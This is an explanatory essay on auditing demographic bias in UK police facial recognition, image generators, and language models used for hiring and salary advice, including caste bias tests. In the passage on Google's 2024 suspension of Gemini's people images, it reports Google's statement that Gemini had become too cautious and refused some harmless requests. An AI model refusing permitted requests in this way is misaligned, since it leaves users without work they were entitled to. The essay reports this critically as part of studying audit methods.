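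The Home Office's main defence of the old system was human review. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check a possible match visually and look for other evidence before acting. These checks should prevent many errors, but the National Physical Laboratory did not test them. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces and their accuracy can depend on their own race and sex and those of the person pictured. A reviewer may also find a false match especially convincing because the software has picked the most similar face out of millions.

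The delay is harder to defend. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by the time the results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces knew of the bias and successfully lobbied to keep using the system, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The complaint had some basis, since fewer suspects can mean more misses as well as fewer false leads. But keeping the system meant accepting a risk that fell unevenly on women, young people and ethnic minorities.

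The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said it seemed clear that police had been using the technology without adequate safeguards.

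### Why fairness metrics disagree

A buyer who wants the fairest program has to decide how to summarise the differences between groups. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias.

According to NIST, an international standard requires two summary measures. The first is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates (for four groups, the fourth root of their product). The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It equals half the average gap between pairs of groups' error rates, divided by the average rate, and ranges from 0 (equal rates) to 1.

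The table compares two hypothetical programs on the same four groups. Lower values count as fairer on every measure.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per 100,000 comparisons in groups 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.1, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 40 |
| Worst rate minus best rate | 9.9 | 30 |
| Worst rate divided by best rate | 100 | 4 |
| Worst rate divided by geometric mean | 3.2 | 2.8 |
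| Gini coefficient | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The two measures in the standard rank the programs in opposite orders. Program A is better for groups 1 and 4 and no worse for the others, but both measures based on the worst group's ratio rank program B higher. A scores worse on them because it works extremely well for group 1. Biometric Update reported that NIST discussed this problem in 2022 but still considered the ratio to the geometric mean the leading candidate.

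The UK results show the same conflict in real software. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black people was about 138 times the rate for White people, and the difference was 5.5 percentage points. At 0.7, the ratio fell to 4.4, but the difference rose to 39 points. A certifier who looked only at the ratio would prefer 0.7, even though more than half of the searches for Black people who were not in the database wrongly returned a match at that threshold.

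The ratio of 138 is also sensitive to who was in the sample. The standard error of the White false positive rate was as large as the rate itself, which suggests that all the false positives in that group came from a single volunteer. Without that volunteer, the White rate would have been zero and the ratio infinite.

A certifier could avoid rewarding worse performance by setting a maximum false match rate that every group must meet. NIST similarly advises owners to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives. The certifier would also need a maximum miss rate for every group, because a program that never reported a match would otherwise pass.

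## Race labels in audits of image generators and language models

The volunteers in the British face recognition test could state their own ethnicity, but a face made by an image generator belongs to nobody, so its race label must come from a viewer or a classifier. An observed label is the right kind for an audit because the concern is how viewers perceive the faces. A school might worry, for example, that pupils who ask for pictures of lawyers see only White people. But viewers disagree, and auditors usually have far too many images for people to label.

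Tests of language models raise a similar problem. An invented applicant has no race, so testers usually signal one with a name.

### How an audit labels generated faces

An auditor starts with prompts such as "a person who works as a lawyer" and generates many images from each, because the same prompt gives a different image every time. A person or a classifier labels each face by race. The auditor then compares each group's share of the images with a target, such as its share of real lawyers.

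Labelling errors carry over into that comparison. In this hypothetical example, a classifier labels 1,000 images that people have also labelled:

| People's label | Classifier: White | Classifier: Black | Classifier: Hispanic | Classifier: Asian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 510 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 600 |
| Black | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Hispanic | 40 | 0 | 140 | 20 | 200 |
| Asian | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
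| Total | 550 | 95 | 245 | 110 | 1,000 |

The classifier agrees with people on 83.5% of the images, but it labels 24.5% of them Hispanic instead of 20%, and 55% White instead of 60%. If the target were 60% White, 20% Hispanic, 10% Black and 10% Asian, the generator would match it exactly, yet the audit would show too many Hispanic people and too few White people.

The same errors can also hide a real problem. If another generator drew no Hispanic people, and its images were 80% White, 10% Black and 10% Asian, the classifier would still label 13.5% of them Hispanic at the same error rates.

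An auditor who has people label a sample of the images can correct for this:

True share = (measured share − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Here *h* is the share of Hispanic faces that the classifier labels Hispanic (70% in the table), and *f* is the share of other faces that it wrongly labels Hispanic (105 of 800, or 13.1%). The result is (24.5 − 13.1) / (70 − 13.1) = 20%, which is correct. But *f* depends on which other faces the generator draws, so the auditor needs a new sample for each generator.

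### Generated portraits compared with the census

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, from November 2026, tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell. Each prompt named an occupation, a place or a surname, as in "A person from Baltimore". The researchers used 50 prompts of each kind and generated 100 images per prompt, or 15,000 per model. They could look up the racial make-up of each occupation, place or surname in US census data.

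Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every image as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 of the images. Their kappa with each other was 0.786, and their average kappa with Gemini was 0.715. For the Hispanic category, agreement among the three was only 0.463. Gemini tended to label people Hispanic when the researchers labelled them White, as the classifier does in the table above. The results for Hispanic and White people are less certain than those for Black people, because few of these disagreements involved Black people.

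The researchers compared the images with the census using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the images and its share in the census. A distance of 0.31 means that 31% of the images would have to change category to match the census.

| Model | Average distance from the census | Average lightness of faces labelled Black (0 to 100) |
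|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | 48.0 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 50.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 31.5 |

Little of this is due to chance, since a generator that followed the 60/20/10/10 target above would have an average distance of about 0.06 with 100 images per prompt. But the averages do not describe typical requests, because the researchers picked occupations, places and surnames that were prominent for each racial group.

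All three models generated too few images of Black people. Gemini labelled only 172 of Imagen's images Black, about 1%, and Imagen's Black share was below the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%. Surnames strongly associated with one national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, gave distances below 0.1 in every model. For surnames more common among Black Americans, such as Charles, the models generated too few Black people. Some errors went against stereotypes. For example, Stable Diffusion generated too many Asian chief executives and too few Asian nail technicians.

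The racial mix of Stable Diffusion's images was furthest from the census, but they had the widest range of skin tones and the darkest skin on average. Its Black faces were far darker than Imagen's, a difference that a count of Black faces does not record. Flux tended to generate lighter-skinned Black people when the prompt named an occupation than when it named a place or surname. The researchers found no significant link between skin tone and an occupation's pay.

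They also reported that faces labelled Black resembled one another more than faces in other groups did, which could mean that the models generate a narrower range of Black faces. This evidence is weaker, because they measured resemblance partly with face recognition software. NIST's tests show that such software often gives higher similarity scores to two different people in some groups than in others, so it might have produced the same pattern even if the faces were equally varied. Running the same measurement on photographs of real people would show how much of the difference comes from the software.

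### What Gemini and GPT draw when asked for "a person"

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, from February 2026, tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 with prompts that gave no clue to race. The prompts were for photorealistic pictures of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Each model produced 400 images per prompt, for a total of 3,200. A program called DeepFace labelled race and gender. Separate software adjusted each image for lighting, measured skin colour and matched it to several skin tone scales.

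| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Labelled Latino | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Labelled Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Fitzpatrick types I and II (lightest) | 55% | 92% |
| Fitzpatrick type III | 30% | 8% |
| Fitzpatrick types IV to VI (darkest) | 15% | 0.3% |
| Labelled women | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Gemini and GPT look almost the same when compared by race label, but Gemini drew many people with medium skin tones and GPT drew hardly any.

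The two sets of labels also conflict. DeepFace labelled 38 of GPT's 1,600 images Black, but only about four of the 1,600 had skin of type IV or darker, so at least 34 of the people labelled Black must have had skin of type III or lighter. A few could be light-skinned Black people, but such a large number suggests that DeepFace mislabelled faces or that the lighting adjustment made dark skin look too pale. The images are public, so another researcher could check which happened.

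The paper suggests that makeup explains some of the variation in skin tone, because the models often gave women blush and warm colouring, and Gemini drew mostly women. GPT's results do not fit this explanation well, because its average skin tone was almost the same for "a human being" (99% men, 3.50 on the ten-shade Monk scale) as for "someone" (72.5% women, 3.42). Makeup is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference in skin tone between GPT and Gemini.

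### Choosing a target

A result of 96% White is far from the make-up of both the United States and the world, so the exact target hardly matters for "a person". For most prompts it matters a great deal. Suppose a generator draws 100 doctors, of whom 70 are White, 15 Asian, 5 Black and 10 of other groups:

| Target | White | Asian | Black | Other | Distance from the 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
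| Shares among real doctors | 55% | 20% | 6% | 19% | 0.15 |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.45 |
| Shares chosen by a clinic in a mostly Black city | 20% | 5% | 70% | 5% | 0.65 |

Images that match the real workforce are accurate but repeat past exclusion. About 5% of US lawyers are Black, so a generator that matched the workforce would show one Black lawyer in every 20 pictures of lawyers. Giving each group an equal share avoids this, but the size of the share depends on how many groups are listed. White people get 25% of the images if there are four groups, and 50% if the only groups are White and non-White. With the seven federal categories from 2024, every group gets about 14%, including Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, who make up less than 1% of the US population.

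*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, April 2026) describes a system that lets users set the target racial mix of generated images, using equal shares, real statistics or their own figures. If the user chooses statistics, a language model looks up the racial make-up of the occupation, lists its sources and gives a confidence level. The system then splits the request into separate prompts, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and generates images from each in proportion to the target. It records the target so that an auditor can later see what mix the images were meant to show.

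The researchers tested the system on 30 occupations and six other prompts, with 50 images for each prompt and target. Without a target, their main image generator produced Fitzpatrick skin type II in 69% of images of high-status workers and types V or VI in fewer than 2%. For low-status workers, types V and VI made up more than 48%. When the system gave each racial group an equal share, type II fell to 27% for high-status jobs, and types V and VI rose to 30%.

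#### Race in the prompt, skin tone in the check

Nizam and Davis write race into the prompts because labour statistics group workers by race, but they check the images by skin tone because they do not think software can reliably identify race from a face. Checking skin tone avoids the labelling errors in the confusion table above, but it cannot show whether a racial target was met. A target of 20% Asian doctors, for example, does not correspond to any particular share of light, medium and dark skin.

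Their main measure adds up the squared differences between the observed shares of light, medium and dark skin and one third each. The average across the 30 occupations fell from 0.129 to 0.030, so the images became much more varied. But the prompts asked for equal numbers of people from each racial group, not each skin tone, so a perfect response could still have scored badly.

Two older methods made the images less balanced than no intervention, with average errors of 0.378 and 0.335. With one of them, EntiGen, 93% of images of low-status workers showed dark skin. Nizam and Davis attribute this to captions in the training data, which often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so a request for dark skin has a strong effect and a request for light skin has little. They did not test whether their own method alters clothing or settings along with skin.

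For some prompts, Nizam and Davis rejected statistics as a basis for targets. The generator tended to draw darker skin for "a person suspected of a crime", but they decided against using arrest records to set a target because arrests also reflect where and whom the police choose to search. They instead set a target of equal numbers of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and the system came within two percentage points of the target share for each type.

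#### Google's suspension of images of people

A target that suits one request can be absurd for another. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after Gemini depicted German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly inappropriate. It also said Gemini had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

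Racial variety in generated images corrects a skewed default when the prompt is "a doctor", but it falsifies history when the prompt is "a German soldier in 1943". An audit that used only occupations would have missed this problem in Gemini and might have given it a high score for diversity. Auditors therefore also need prompts whose historical setting limits who should appear.

Nizam and Davis's system could make a similar mistake. When its language model finds no reliable statistics, it defaults to equal numbers of all six skin types, which would be wrong for the soldier. The user could choose another target, and because the system records the target it used, the cause of the mistake would at least be easy to find.

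### Names in tests of language models

Economists have long tested employers by sending them pairs of equivalent applications under names common among Black or White Americans. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models a similar test. They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but different names. They showed each model one applicant at a time and had it answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

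The table shows seven of the models. A positive gap means that applicants with White-sounding names got more "yes" answers.

| Model | Gap in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.61 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | Yes |

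GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, though two of those results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues think developers' later training against bias caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so the results do not show how other models of that time behaved.

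The average gap can also be small even when a model's answers often change with the applicant's name. Llama 3.1 8B selected only one of the two applicants for an interview in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. It selected the applicant with the Black-sounding name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the other applicant in about 1,460, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average.

#### Results depend on the task

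In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models rate people described in short texts, changing the names. Eighteen models rated people with Black-sounding names as more aggressive. Seventeen rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, and 18 rated them as less confident. But in hiring decisions, the models tended to favour minority names. Hiring may be the task where developers have worked hardest to remove bias against minorities. A company that tested only hiring decisions could wrongly conclude that its model had no stereotypes about Black people.

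An audit's results also depend on the form of the question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the experiment's 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction. Asking the models to rank applicants instead of rating them had effects almost as large as changing the names.

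Auditors can also mistake random variation for bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found this error in an early draft of *AgentFairBench*, where they had compared the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups with the gap between two runs of the same application. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, two runs differ by 1.13 points on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by 2.53. The ratio is therefore about 2.25 even when names have no effect, so the draft's ratio of 2.4 was almost entirely noise.

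After correcting this, they found a small but consistent effect in some hiring tests, where White men's names received the lowest scores. Gao and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in newer models.

#### What else a name signals

Names signal social class as well as race, and some are more familiar than others. Morla and colleagues checked how models interpreted the names in their test. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class they inferred closely followed race. Morla and colleagues conclude that no test based on names can fully separate race, class and familiarity.

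Names also signal age, because they go in and out of fashion. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to complete sentences by choosing between two first names. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, the name's popularity and race. If a test compared White-sounding names typical of people born in 1950 with Black-sounding names typical of people born in 1990, some of the measured racial gap could be due to age.

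Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by giving both applicants the same stated age, but their names could still suggest different social classes. A developer who wants to remove the bias, or a court that must decide whether race caused it, needs to separate the effects of race and class, although the distinction may not matter to an applicant who loses an interview because of her name. Testers could compare Black- and White-sounding names that people associate with the same class, but this leaves out many of the names that applicants have.

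### Tests for caste bias

In India, surnames often signal caste, a hereditary ranking with Brahmins at the top and Dalits, once called "untouchable", at the bottom. US federal forms have no box for caste. Even an audit that used the detailed category "Asian Indian" would put a Brahmin and a Dalit in the same group, so it could not detect a hiring program that favoured one over the other.

In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with 39,150 prompts in English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In each prompt, an Indian technology worker or graduate asked about money, such as what salary to expect or what to charge a customer. The researchers changed one detail at a time, such as the person's caste, for which they used 24 labels. Because the prompts stated the caste outright, the results do not depend on what else a surname might suggest.

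The gap between two answers is their difference as a percentage of their average. If a model suggests a salary of 1,000,000 rupees for one caste and 1,100,000 for another, the gap is 100,000 / 1,050,000 = 9.5%. The last column below shows how consistently each model ranked the castes across English prompts, from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (the same order every time).

| Model | Average caste gap, English | Average caste gap, Hinglish | Consistency of ranking, English |
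|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 8.4% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 6.6% | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% | 15.0% | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 11.4% | 0.27 |
| GLM 5.1 | 16.8% | 19.4% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 19.3% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4% | 39.3% | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.4% | 26.9% | 0.15 |
| Sarvam 105B | 38.3% | 35.6% | 0.09 |

The largest gap in English came from Sarvam, a model developed in India. But these averages measure only the size of the gaps, not which castes the models favoured. A model that gave Dalits more than Brahmins half the time and less the other half could have the same average gap as one that always gave Dalits less.

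Much of the gap between castes may come from instability in the models' answers. Within each model, the gaps between religions, regions and genders were often about as large as those between castes. Sarvam's gaps for religion, region and gender ranged from 40% to 41%, compared with 38% for caste. Rewording the question also changed Sarvam's ranking of castes almost completely. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the user's favourite sport, would show how much the answers vary for reasons unrelated to caste.

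The Claude models had smaller gaps but ranked the castes more consistently, which is better evidence of a systematic, though weak, preference. Nair and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the size of the gaps and the consistency of the rankings. Inconsistent answers also harm people asking for advice, since a random underestimate could lead them to accept too little pay.

Tests that use names have had mixed results. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), one 2025 study found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste.

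*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) describes a small test of Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, every model gave a dominant-caste surname. When asked to name someone doing manual scavenging, the illegal practice of removing human waste by hand, Grok gave Valmiki, a surname associated with communities forced into this work. When Gemini polished a researcher's email, it deleted the word "Dalit", which he had used to describe himself. The Center gives examples but no counts, so the test doesn't show how often these errors occur.

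India has no binding requirement to test AI systems for caste bias. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate says that developers often treat caste bias as a flaw to manage with safety filters and content moderation, and wants them to test for it and publish the results before release. Its criticism of filters is convincing for advice about money, because a filter that can block a slur would not catch a salary estimate that was 10% too low for a Dalit graduate. The estimate would look normal on its own.
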